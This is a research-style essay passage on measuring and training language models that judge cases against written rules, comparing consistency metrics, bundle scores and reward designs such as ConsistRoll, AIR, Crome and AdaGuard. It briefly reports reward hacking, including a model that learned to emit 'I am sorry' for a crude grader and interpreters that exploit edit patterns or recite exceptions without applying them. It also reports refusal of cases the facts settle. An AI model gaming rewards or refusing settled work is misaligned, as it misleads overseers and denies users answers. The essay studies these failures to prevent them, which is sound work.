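| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
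| Literalist | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful reader, 10% independent errors | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The refuser's S is 1 only if two refusals count as the same verdict. If every refusal counts as a failure, its index is −1. The literalist responds to the edit in Case 1 but not to the one in Case 2, so its C is 0.5. The careful reader's verdicts on a case and its edited version differ when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is again 0.82. The careful reader now ranks above the literalist, whereas the consistency reward ranked it last.

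Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that built LexGuard, measured the same two quantities in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, for models that judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. An edit that should change the verdict might turn "some" into "all", while one that should not might reorder the clauses. Seven judges, mostly small and cheap models, averaged 0.945 for S and 0.319 for C, which gives an index of 0.26. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.48. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 98% of the edits that should not have changed it, but also after 91% of those that should have. Its index was 0.07, barely above what a constant answer would score.

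Chen and colleagues would object to the index. They argue that no single number can replace S and C, because a judge with S = 0.945 and C = 0.319 gets the same total as one with the values swapped, although the first is inert and the second is erratic. They also point out that a judge's threshold for finding a violation affects both values. A judge that requires only 50% confidence may change its verdict more often, after every kind of edit, than one that requires 90%. They therefore asked each judge for a graded score, chose the threshold themselves, and compared C only where S was at least 0.90. A developer can follow this advice and still use the index, as long as they report S and C beside it.

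The last row of the table shows a more serious flaw. An interpreter that gets every case wrong earns a perfect 1, because it keeps its verdict after rewording and changes it after every material edit. Chen and colleagues define a valid judge as one that does both every time, so the always-wrong interpreter meets their definition too. An interpreter could get every case wrong if the prompt asked whether the employee had complied and the software read "yes" as "violation". Somebody therefore also has to check that verdicts change in the right direction.

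### Four verdicts, all correct

A bundle is a group of closely related examples scored as a unit. For a rule interpreter, a useful bundle has four descriptions: two wordings of a case and two wordings of its edited version, where the edit reverses the correct verdict. The bundle score is the share of bundles in which the interpreter judges all four correctly:

B = (1/n) · Σ 1[v₁ = v₂ = y and v₃ = v₄ = y*], summed over the n bundles,

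where v₁ and v₂ are the verdicts on the original case, v₃ and v₄ are the verdicts on the edited one, y is the correct verdict before the edit, and y* is the correct verdict after it.

A constant answer always fails, because every bundle requires both verdicts. The recipient-only model also fails, because its verdict never changes within a bundle. The refuser fails because a refusal is not a correct verdict on a case that the facts settle. The always-wrong interpreter fails all four parts of each bundle. The coin-tosser succeeds with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and the careful reader with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

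*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) offers a real example. It gave models pairs of questions about images, with opposite correct answers, but withheld the images. Four models got exactly 50% of the questions right but never got both questions in a pair right. Without the images, the two requests in a pair were identical, so a model that gave the same answer to both got one right and one wrong.

The bundle score still depends on how an interpreter's errors are distributed across bundles. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, show that for bundles of two, an interpreter with accuracy A must score between 2A − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and A. The same counting gives a range from 4A − 3 to A for bundles of four, so an interpreter with 90% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. If the careful reader made identical mistakes on both wordings, its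 bundle score would rise from 0.66 to 0.81 and its consistency reward would rise to 1, with no gain in accuracy.

Johnson and Marasović suggest reporting how a model compares with an equally accurate one whose errors fall at random. In their example with 100 bundles of two, a model with 75% accuracy and a bundle score of 55% beats one with 65% accuracy and a bundle score of 45%. Yet only 37% of the possible arrangements of the first model's errors would give it a score that low or lower, compared with 93% for the second. The second model's errors are concentrated in fewer bundles than random placement would usually produce. Johnson and Marasović treat this as a good sign, but for a rule interpreter it is also a reason to look at the failed bundles, because a literalist's errors are concentrated in the cases with an exception.

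More wordings per bundle would make the test stricter, but also less informative about weak models. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) groups questions in sets of eight and finds that models performing at about chance on single questions score near zero. Even the careful reader would get all eight right in only 43% of such groups.

### Why the literalist can still win

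The literalist scores 0.5 only because one of the two bundles in the example depends on the exception. If the share of such bundles is q, the literalist scores 1 − q. If a company built its test from a random sample of transfers and found emergencies in 2% of them, the literalist would score 0.98 and the careful reader would still score 0.66.

Adding more emergencies would lower the literalist's total, but any proportion chosen would be arbitrary. It is better to score each exception and each element of the rule separately and publish the lowest score alongside the average. The literalist scores 1 on approval and 0 on danger, so its lowest score is 0. The careful reader scores 0.66 on both. Each group needs enough bundles for its score to be reliable. With 50 bundles, a score of 0.66 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

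Separating results by type of edit is also useful in practice. Chen and colleagues found that judges changed their verdict 45% of the time when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "often" to "always", but only 21% of the time when it deleted a hedge such as "may". Gardner and colleagues recommend labelling each edit by type when writing it, because categorizing errors afterwards is less reliable.

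An unfaithful interpreter can get a perfect score even when the bundle includes every element of the rule. The running example includes both approval and danger, but none of its descriptions has both at once. Two of the 16 interpreters that sort cases by those two facts therefore get a perfect bundle score. One is faithful, but the other finds a violation when an employee shares a record in an emergency with a manager's approval, which makes no sense. To rule it out, the tester has to add written approval to Case 2. The verdict should stay "no violation", although the same edit reverses the verdict in Case 1. Whether a fact is material can depend on the other facts, so a tester cannot label "adding approval" a should-change edit for every case.

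The dangers also need to vary. If every emergency involves an unconscious patient, an interpreter could pass the test by looking for the word "unconscious". Other bundles might involve a customer whose stalker has found her address, or one who has bought contaminated food.

For a rule with five material facts, nobody will write bundles for all 32 combinations and every wording. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power", and the same is true of bundles. A failure proves that the interpreter misreads something, but an interpreter could pass every bundle and still misread the rule in a case nobody tested.

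An interpreter might also pass without using the rule. Most people would guess that sending customer records to a marketing firm without approval is wrong, and that helping an unconscious patient is fine. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) checked for this in legal multiple-choice tests by showing a model the four answer options without the question, eight times in shuffled order, and rejecting any item the model got right at least five times. The model got 1,419 items right all eight times, while chance alone would produce about 0.2 such items.

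A tester could similarly show an interpreter the case without the rule. But yes-or-no verdicts are easier to guess, so a stronger safeguard is to include bundles that keep the facts and edit the rule, as *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* does. If the tester deletes the "unless" clause, an interpreter that ignores the rule still sees the same Case 2, so it cannot complete the bundle, just as a model cannot when it answers without the image.

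### Slips, misreadings and familiar edits

With one run per description, a tester cannot distinguish a careful reader who slips from a reader who has misunderstood the rule. If the tester runs each description five times and takes the majority verdict, an independent error rate of 10% per run falls to 0.9%, and the careful reader's bundle score rises from 0.66 to about 0.97. The literalist makes the same mistake every time, so its score stays at 0.5.

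Both scores are worth publishing. The majority score comes closer to measuring how the interpreter reads the rule, while the single-run score describes what an employee would face if the company asked the model once.

The tester should also keep whole types of edit, and preferably whole rules, out of training, for instance by training on edits about approval and testing on edits about danger. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model did well only on pairs built like its training pairs. Testing on a random tenth of the bundles would not reveal such a failure, because those bundles would contain the same types of edit as the training data. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training for a similar reason.

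The same caution applies to models that help write the test. Chen and colleagues used three separate model families to generate the edits, check them and act as judges. If one model did all three jobs, it might not write the kind of edit it cannot recognise.

### Who decides that a fact is material

Every score in this section depends on someone deciding whether an edit changes the correct verdict. If a language model makes that decision, the test may only measure agreement between models. In Chen and colleagues' study, three people labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. They confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 should-change pairs. Chen and colleagues kept only 96 of the 190 should-not-change pairs, mainly because they had decided in advance to drop any type of edit with annotator agreement below 75%, and two of the five types fell below that threshold.

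The rejected edits show how easily an "irrelevant" addition can change what a sentence claims. A model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. In a privacy case, adding "as usual" to "she emailed the file to the clinic" might similarly suggest that the company had approved an arrangement. In 67% of one batch of 46 edits, most annotators judged that the model's padding had changed the claim. Automatic filtering reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about edits that described something more precisely. One thought these changed the claim, while the other two almost never did.

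Lawyers disagree more, at least when the question is open-ended. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two human-rights lawyers the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had them mark the words that supported their predicted outcome. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across 76 combinations of a case and an article of the European Convention, kappa averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56.

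Those figures probably exaggerate how often lawyers would disagree about a bundle. Two lawyers can mark different sentences about the same fact, and choosing words from a description of nearly 2,800 words is harder than deciding whether one given change reverses the outcome. Chen and colleagues' three annotators answered a narrow question about short texts and reached a comparable kappa of 0.78, though they were not judging law.

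Xu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to missing context. The experts knew which article the applicant had invoked, but not always which part of it, or whether it was the main complaint. A tester can fix this by giving certifiers the whole rule and a specific question. Writing clear instructions still takes work. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) report in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* that four legal experts went through twelve pilot decisions in four rounds before settling their guidelines, partly to define when a passage "supports" an outcome.

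Other disagreements come from the rule itself, as in the case of the careless manager who let an employee post records on a public website. A lawyer who follows the text would say the manager's approval turns a violation into a permitted act, while one who follows the purpose would say it changes nothing. Each would mark the other's preferred interpreter as wrong. The person who wrote a company policy can settle the question and amend the text, but nobody below a court has that authority over a statute.

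Where certifiers disagree, the tester should exclude the case from the main score and report it separately, or publish one score for each reading. A majority vote would hide the dispute and penalise an interpreter for holding the minority view. Chen and colleagues used majority labels but repeated their main comparison on the 217 pairs where all three annotators agreed, and the result was almost the same. Removing disputed cases makes the test easier than the real work, since companies most need help with those cases. A high bundle score therefore means the interpreter agrees with its certifiers about clear cases.

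### What the labels cost

For most of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes to write each edited example. Dependency parsing, which has complicated labels, took 15 minutes per example. If short descriptions under a company policy take as long to write as examples in the simpler datasets, 200 bundles would take 10 to 30 hours, since each bundle needs an edited version and two rewordings. Three certifiers spending two minutes each on every bundle would add 20 hours.

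A full legal verdict takes far more work, because somebody has to weigh every fact and argument. Labels taken from court records are not always right. Namazov and colleagues checked a widely used 2019 collection of human-rights cases and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were findings of no violation. In most of the others, the court had declared the application inadmissible and never decided whether there was a violation.

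For yes-or-no verdicts, though, a bundle still requires correct answers, because a lawyer who certifies that an edit moves the verdict from "violation" to "no violation" has given both verdicts. A bundle saves work because testers can choose the cases. They can start from one that nobody disputes and change one decisive fact, so no one has to decide whether a two-hour wait is a "serious risk".

Testers can still use weaker labels for disputed phrases. A lawyer who is unsure about the two-hour wait can be sure that a more dangerous delay would not make the employee's conduct worse under the rule. The tester could write a series of cases in which the danger of delay rises from none to near-certain death, and certify the verdicts for only the first and last cases. Lawyers then don't have to agree on where the verdict should change. A faithful interpreter should answer "violation" in the first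 case and "no violation" in the last, and change its verdict only once. The constant answer and the literalist both get the last case wrong.

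## Training for both stability and sensitivity

A developer who has certified bundles for a test can write more for training, but still has to turn them into a training objective. Researchers have published several partial solutions, mostly outside law. They differ in the labels they need and the degenerate strategies they prevent.

### Paying for agreement only when both answers are right

The smallest change to a consistency reward is to withhold it from wrong answers. Zou and colleagues did this in ConsistRoll, their training method for models that answer questions about images. For each question, the model gives two answers about the original image and two about a rotated copy. GRPO then compares all four in one group. Each answer from one image is paired with an answer from the other, and earns

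r = 1[this answer is correct] + λ · 1[both answers in the pair are correct],

with λ = 0.5 by default. If p and p′ are the chances of a correct answer on the two images, the expected reward is ½(p + p′) + λpp′. Repeating a wrong answer earns nothing.

The method requires one correct verdict per case, which applies to every wording of that case. On the four cases of the running example, a faithful interpreter would score an average of 1.5, the careful reader with a 10% error rate about 1.31, the literalist 1.13, the constant answer 0.75 and the refuser 0. This ranking is correct, but it depends on the mix of cases. If emergencies made up only 2% of cases, the literalist would score 1.47 and rank above the careful reader.

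The bonus also adds the least incentive when an interpreter is usually wrong, which is when it most needs help. Raising p increases the expected reward at a rate of ½ + λp′, where p′ is how often the model is right under the other wording. The rate is 0.95 when p′ is 90% and 0.55 when p′ is 10%. For a model that reads the hospital emergency literally, the bonus would therefore add little to the ordinary reward for correctness.

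Zou and colleagues compared ConsistRoll with plain GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model averaged 52.8 in mathematics after ConsistRoll and 50.6 after plain GRPO. On general image questions, it averaged 72.3 after ConsistRoll and 67.8 after plain GRPO. It had scored 71.8 on those questions before either training, so most of ConsistRoll's advantage there came from avoiding the drop seen with plain GRPO. When a smaller model was tested on 754 geometry questions, rotating the image changed whether its answer was correct in 94 cases after ConsistRoll and 120 after plain GRPO.

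In the most relevant comparison, removing the correctness condition, so that the model earned the bonus for any agreement, lowered the overall average from 57.5 to 55.2. The average was 54.9 with plain GRPO and 55.4 with rotated images and no bonus. The model given a bonus for any agreement did not collapse, possibly because it still earned a separate reward for correct answers, though the description leaves this unclear. Its three scores on one hallucination test match the full method's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Raising the bonus weight λ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the average to 56.0.

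None of this measures sensitivity. Rotation can change the answer to a question about what is on the left, so Zou and colleagues searched the questions for words such as "left" and "top" and gave no agreement bonus on questions that contained them. About 7,000 of the 8,082 questions remained eligible for the bonus. The developer of a rule interpreter couldn't rely on such a word list, because a sentence about a manager's approval can matter under one rule but not another.

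### Anchoring open answers to checkable ones

A multiple-choice question about a case is easier to check than a written analysis, because the question has a definite answer while the analysis needs a judge, who may be wrong. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with checkable answers to guide training on open-ended ones. Its method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), groups prompts about the same task. The prompts with checkable answers are the anchors, and the rest are open-ended versions.

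An older approach penalises any difference in performance between the versions. Suppose a model earns 0.9 on the anchor and 0.5 on the open version. The penalty disappears if the open version rises to 0.9, but also if the anchor falls to 0.5. AIR removes the second possibility with the penalty

Ω = Σ (R_c − τ)², summed over the open versions c,

where R_c is the average loss on version c (the reward with its sign reversed) and τ is the average loss on the anchors. The software treats τ as a constant when it calculates the update, so the penalty can change only the open answers.

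Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful requests, moral choices and school mathematics. They counted a group of prompts as correct only if the model handled every prompt in it correctly. The table shows this group accuracy on prompts that other models and procedures generated.

| Training | Safety | Moral choices | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% | 23.1% |
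| GRPO with the older penalty | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% | 18.3% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% | 56.5% |

Wang and colleagues report that out-of-distribution consistency rose from 23.05% to 56.54%, a gain of 33.49 percentage points, which they write as "33.49%". With a different training algorithm, the gain was 24.6 points. The older penalty did worse than no penalty on safety and moral choices, as their analysis predicts. It made little difference in mathematics, where most versions can be checked.

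In another experiment, a crude rule that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry" replaced the judge of open answers. The model trained with plain GRPO learned to produce these phrases, and its answers scored badly with a stronger judge. The model trained with AIR also earned full marks from the crude rule, but its answers scored much higher with the stronger judge.

The main experiments did not measure sensitivity. Group accuracy requires correct answers, which is stricter than agreement, but every prompt in a group has the same intent. The safety prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so a model that treated every request as harmful could do well on them. A test of sensitivity would have added near-identical harmless requests. A model can't do well on the mathematics groups by giving the same answer to every problem, but those groups contain no pairs in which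 a small edit changes the solution.

For a rule interpreter, the anchors could be yes-or-no questions about cases with certified verdicts, and the open versions could be written analyses of the same cases. This would penalise constant answers and refusals, as long as the certified verdicts vary. It would catch literalism only if the correct answers to some anchors depend on the exception. The literalist would always correctly answer an easily checked question such as "Did anyone approve the transfer in writing?"

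AIR also matches reward levels rather than verdicts. If a model analyses emergencies well in prose but does badly on multiple-choice questions about them, the open reward exceeds the anchor's. AIR then penalises the good analyses as if they were reward hacking, which makes the model less likely to produce them.

### Rewarding the right change as well as agreement

Reward models, like rule interpreters, should be both stable and sensitive. Their scores should change with accuracy but not with length or formatting. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on both kinds of pair. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them.

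If s₁ and s₂ are the reward model's scores for two answers, it prefers the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Training pushes P towards 1 for the better answer when a pair differs in a quality that matters, and towards 0.5, a tie, when the pair is neutral. A model that gives everything the same score gets every neutral pair right but leaves P at 0.5 on the pairs where it should be near 1.

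Srivastava and colleagues make the neutral pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the differences between the answers don't matter, and they label the pair a tie. This method works without anyone listing the irrelevant features in advance. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning.

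A developer could adapt this to rules by keeping the facts and swapping the rule. Adding a manager's approval to Case 1 reverses the verdict under the customer-records rule, but has no effect under a rule that customer records must be encrypted before they leave the company. Training on both would teach a model that whether a fact is material depends on the rule. Crome still relies on a language model to decide what matters, though, so a lawyer would have to check the equivalent list for a statute.

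The simplest paired reward for an interpreter would be given for any change in verdict after a should-change edit, without checking whether the verdicts are right. As with the index in the previous section, an interpreter that gets every case wrong would receive the full reward. Whether training moves towards that outcome depends on which verdict the interpreter holds more confidently. Suppose it wrongly finds a violation in the hospital emergency 90% of the time and correctly finds one in the research request 95% of the time. In a simple model where each description has its own adjustable score, training keeps the more confident verdict and reverses the other, so it corrects the emergency. If the interpreter were right about the research request only 80% of the time, it would instead learn to clear that request and keep its literal error about the emergency.

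Checking the direction of the verdict change removes this risk. The reward becomes 1[v = y and v* = y*], where v and v* are the verdicts before and after the edit and y and y* are the correct ones. This blocks constant answers, blanket refusal and indifference to any fact the edits cover, but it does not test sensitivity to facts that nobody edited.

Older research on counterfactually augmented data is mixed on whether such pairs improve training. In this method, somebody edits a labelled example just enough to change its label, and the model trains on both versions. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) found that models trained this way did better on data from new sources but had mixed results on data like their training set. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*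 (2020) tested the method on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones.

Both studies used language models much smaller than current ones, and neither used a paired reward, which is given only when the model gets both halves of a pair right. With supervised training, a model can still learn one half and miss the other.

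Generated edits also need labels. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) reduced the labeling work by having a classifier label the edits. With 1,000 generated edits, a sentiment model's error rate on reviews from new sources was comparable to that of a model trained with 3,400 examples from those sources. But the edits did not significantly improve results on the original CheckList tests. A classifier that labels legal edits would also have to identify which facts are material, and if it failed to, its labels could reproduce a literal reading.

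### Penalising uniform verdicts

A developer with no labels at all can penalise a model for giving too many cases the same verdict. Methods for sorting unlabelled data into groups face a similar problem, since putting everything in one group is perfectly stable. Information-maximising methods address it by raising

I = H(average verdict) − average of H(verdict on each case),

where H is entropy. The first term is high when the verdicts vary across the batch, and the second is low when the model is confident about each case. A constant answer scores 0 because its verdicts never vary. An interpreter that tosses a coin also scores 0 because it is never confident. Some self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images or text, similarly penalise a model whose internal representations hardly vary across a batch.

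This formula does not measure whether each case gets the right verdict, so the recipient-only interpreter scores the maximum of 1 by splitting the four cases evenly. On realistic data, the penalty can even favour literalism. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transfers are real violations and 20 others are emergencies without approval. A faithful interpreter flags the 50 violations and scores 0.29. A literalist also flags the 20 emergencies and scores 0.37, because 70 is slightly closer to an even split.

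A target of 5% violations would reverse that order, but the penalty for finding 7% would be tiny. An interpreter could also meet the target exactly by flagging the wrong 50 transfers. Ding's experiment with digits showed the same weakness when a balance bonus produced varied but meaningless answers.

A developer who has labels can balance the reward instead of the verdicts. AdaGuard, a system described below, averages its correctness reward separately over violations and non-violations, then averages the two results. Suppose ten policies apply to a message and it violates one of them. A model that answers "compliance" every time, without giving reasons, earns 1 for each correct verdict and loses 0.5 for the wrong one. Its average reward is 0.85 over all ten policies but 0.25 with balancing.

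This makes the constant answer much less attractive but barely changes the literalist's reward. In the example with 1,000 transfers, the 20 emergencies are only about 2% of the lawful transfers, so the literalist loses very little reward by getting all of them wrong. The developer would have to balance the reward by exception as well as by verdict.

### Grading the clause and the exception

An interpreter can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. The interpreter that checks only the recipient clears the employee who sent the allergy record because a hospital received it. A grader who reads the interpreter's reasoning could spot this without testing the interpreter on an edited case.

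Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, built such a grader into the training of a system that checks users' messages against written policies. The operator supplies the policies when the system runs, so the model has to read rules it has never seen. During GRPO, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores the written reasoning from 0 to 5 on eight criteria. Four of them bear directly on rule interpretation:

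- whether the reasoning describes the policy's scope accurately and identifies the relevant clause;
- whether it recognises each exception and evaluates whether it applies;
- whether it identifies the fact that decides the case;
- whether it applies only rules that the policy contains.

On the exceptions criterion, reasoning that ignores a material exception gets 1. Reasoning that mentions the exception without evaluating it gets 3.

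The overall score Q changes the reward for the verdict. A correct verdict's reward is multiplied by

m(Q) = 1 + 0.25 · (Q − 3),

which is 1.5 for excellent reasoning and 0.5 for a score of 1. Kazemi Rad and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1 when the model also gets the verdict right without written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to write needless analyses. Good reasoning never reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict, but poor reasoning increases it. Suppose an interpreter cleared the hospital employee because "hospitals are trustworthy", and the grader scored that reasoning 1. The interpreter would earn a third of the reward for an excellent analysis, or half of it if the cap applied.

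The measured benefit was small. In one configuration, adding the judge raised F1 on new policies from 78.1 to 80.0. But two versions without the component that controls when the model writes out its reasoning, which therefore reasoned about every policy, also reached about 80. One of them had no judge. The judge therefore mainly preserved accuracy when the model reasoned about fewer policies. The experiment removed the whole judge, so the contribution of the exceptions criterion is unknown.

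Near the end of training, written reasoning changed the verdict from wrong to correct on about 23% of the policies that the model chose to reason about, and from correct to wrong on about 17%.

Clause-level grading needs correct verdicts and a competent grader. A grader that reads rules literally may accept an analysis that dismisses the exception in a single sentence. Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their judge has style and content biases. The model being trained can also learn to recite every exception and then give the verdict it would have given anyway. The refusals in *Blind Refusal* show that a model can mention a consideration without acting on it.

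A developer can test for this by editing the rule. If an interpreter gives the "unless" clause as its reason for clearing the employee in the hospital case, deleting the clause should change the verdict. If the interpreter still clears the employee, it was relying on something else.

### One combined reward

The table compares the five approaches as a developer might apply them to rule interpretation.

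| Signal | Labels needed | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-gated agreement | The verdict on each case | Constant answers, refusal | Literalism, if exceptions are rare |
| Anchoring | Answers to the checkable questions | Constant answers, if the anchors vary | Literalism, if no anchor tests an exception |
| Paired edits | The verdict before and after each edit | Indifference to the edited facts | Misreading of facts nobody edited |
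| Batch-diversity penalty | None | Constant answers | Literalism, deciding by recipient |
| Clause-level grading | Verdicts and a reliable grader | Right verdicts for wrong reasons | Recited exceptions, the grader's own errors |

Several of these can go into one reward. For a bundle with two wordings of a case and two of its edited version, let

R = S + β · C − γ · U.

S is the share of the two rewordings that leave the verdict unchanged. C is the share of the two before-and-after pairs in which both verdicts are correct. U is the share of the four descriptions that the interpreter refuses to judge even though the facts settle the case. Two refusals count as the same verdict in S, so γ has to discourage refusal. The S term needs no verdict labels, so a developer can also use it alone on disputed cases.

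The table applies the formula to the running example and adds an interpreter that judges Case 1 and its edited version correctly but refuses both hospital cases.

| Interpreter | S | C | U | β = 0, γ = 0 | β = 0.4, γ = 0.25 | β = 1, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Careful reader, 10% independent errors | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
| Literalist | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
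| Refuses hospital cases | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| Always "violation" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipient only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When β, the weight on change, is zero, the careful reader scores lowest. It scores higher than the constant answer once β exceeds about 0.22, and higher than the literalist once β exceeds about 0.58. But if only 2% of the bundles involved emergencies, the literalist's C would be 0.98, and the literalist would outscore the careful reader at any β. The developer therefore has to train on similar numbers of bundles for each exception and each element of the rule, even those that are rare in practice.

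Even with the right ranking, training may not reach the top of the table. Take a model that always judges the research request correctly but judges the emergency correctly only with probability p. Its expected reward on that bundle is

R = 1 − p + p² + βp,

which rises with p only if β > 1 − 2p. If p is 0.1, β has to exceed 0.8. With β = 0.6, the faithful reading earns more than the literal one (1.6 against 1), but small steps towards it lower the reward, because a model that is right only some of the time contradicts itself between wordings. Training would push this model back towards literalism.

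Correctness gating solves the problem by having S count a match only when both verdicts are right. The slope then becomes β + p, which is positive whenever β is positive. A developer could use the gated version on certified bundles and plain agreement only on disputed cases. The model must still judge the emergency case correctly some of the time, because GRPO cannot reinforce a verdict the model never produces.

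If every training case contains enough facts for a verdict, refusing is always a mistake, and a penalty for refusing will teach the model to guess. Some bundles should therefore omit a decisive fact, as in the case of the clinic that received a record for a customer whose condition nobody described. Refusing would be correct there and should receive the same reward as a correct verdict. The edited version would state the customer's condition and require a verdict.

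### Shortcuts that a sensitivity reward invites

No published experiment appears to have trained a legal interpreter with both a reward for stability under irrelevant edits and a reward for correct changes after material ones. The closest legal work, the PROSE study, fine-tuned models on pairs of criminal cases but did not reward agreement between wordings. AdaGuard trained on varied policies and correct verdicts, without paired edits. The evidence on what a combined reward would do therefore comes from related tasks.

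One likely shortcut is to recognise edited text. Suppose a language model writes the edited cases by adding a sentence at the end, and most of the original cases are violations. An interpreter could then score well by answering "no violation" whenever the last sentence looks like an addition. The fine-tuned Qwen model in the PROSE study seems to have learned a similar shortcut, since it did well only on pairs built like its training pairs.

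Developers can keep the shortcut from earning reward by varying what an edit does. Half of the material edits should turn a violation into a permitted act, and half should do the reverse. The same added sentence should also appear where it doesn't change the verdict, as when a manager approves the transfer in the hospital emergency. Swapping the rule, as in the encryption example, does this without altering the case. Crome's gains suggest such neutral pairs can help, though it trained reward models on general questions.

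An interpreter might also learn to change its verdict whenever a negation appears, because many material edits add or remove a "not" or a "without". Han and Kim's tests show that negated wording of a rule changes some verdicts that should stay the same. The training set should therefore include negations that don't affect the verdict, such as "The employee did not use a courier", and material changes that contain no negation, such as "A manager had signed the request that morning." Nobody has yet measured how well this works for a rule interpreter.

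Rewarding a model for changing its answers can make it oversensitive in general. The 2020 SNLI study found that edited training examples sometimes made models less robust on specially constructed challenge examples. The 2021 study of social computing also found lower scores on adversarial examples, but its comparison favoured the ordinary models because the adversarial examples were generated from the ordinary data. The models trained on edits did not show a steeper drop in performance than the others. In the PROSE study, the correction that reduced unjustified convictions also made Qwen reject more of the well-supported charges.

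Rewarding stability only across rewordings does little to prevent oversensitivity, because an interpreter could learn to ignore phrasing and still change its answer with every new fact. The stability term should also cover changes to immaterial facts, such as the courier, time of day or type of customer. During training, the developer can track how often these changes flip the answer on held-out cases, and reduce β if that rate starts to rise.

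The last shortcut is to learn which features the editors tend to change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that edited examples help only with the features that the editors changed. This may be acceptable for a single company policy, because the company's lawyers can list the material facts and edit each one. It is a more serious limit for an interpreter that has to read new rules, whose exceptions nobody anticipated during training.

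More varied edits seem to help. In the same study, models performed better on unfamiliar data when the training set contained more types of edit but stayed the same size. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser rewrites, which change more than the minimum, produced better sentiment classifiers than minimal edits did. For rules, a lawyer has to check each additional change in a looser rewrite, since it could be material. A mixture is probably sensible, with minimal edits to isolate each fact and looser rewrites to stop the model from relying on a familiar pattern.

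Using several models to write and check the edits would also help. AdaGuard used three sets of instructions to generate complicated policies, including some with exceptions and borderline cases. But one model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the example reasoning, helped estimate which cases were difficult and graded the reasoning during training. If that model overlooks a certain kind of exception, it could do so at all three stages.

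Collecting more edits may help little. In the 2021 investigation, edited SNLI data helped with unfamiliar examples only when the training set had fewer than 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data did better, probably because it covered a wider range of features. A developer with money for another thousand bundles should therefore probably spend it on new rules and new kinds of exception before writing more versions of the hospital case.
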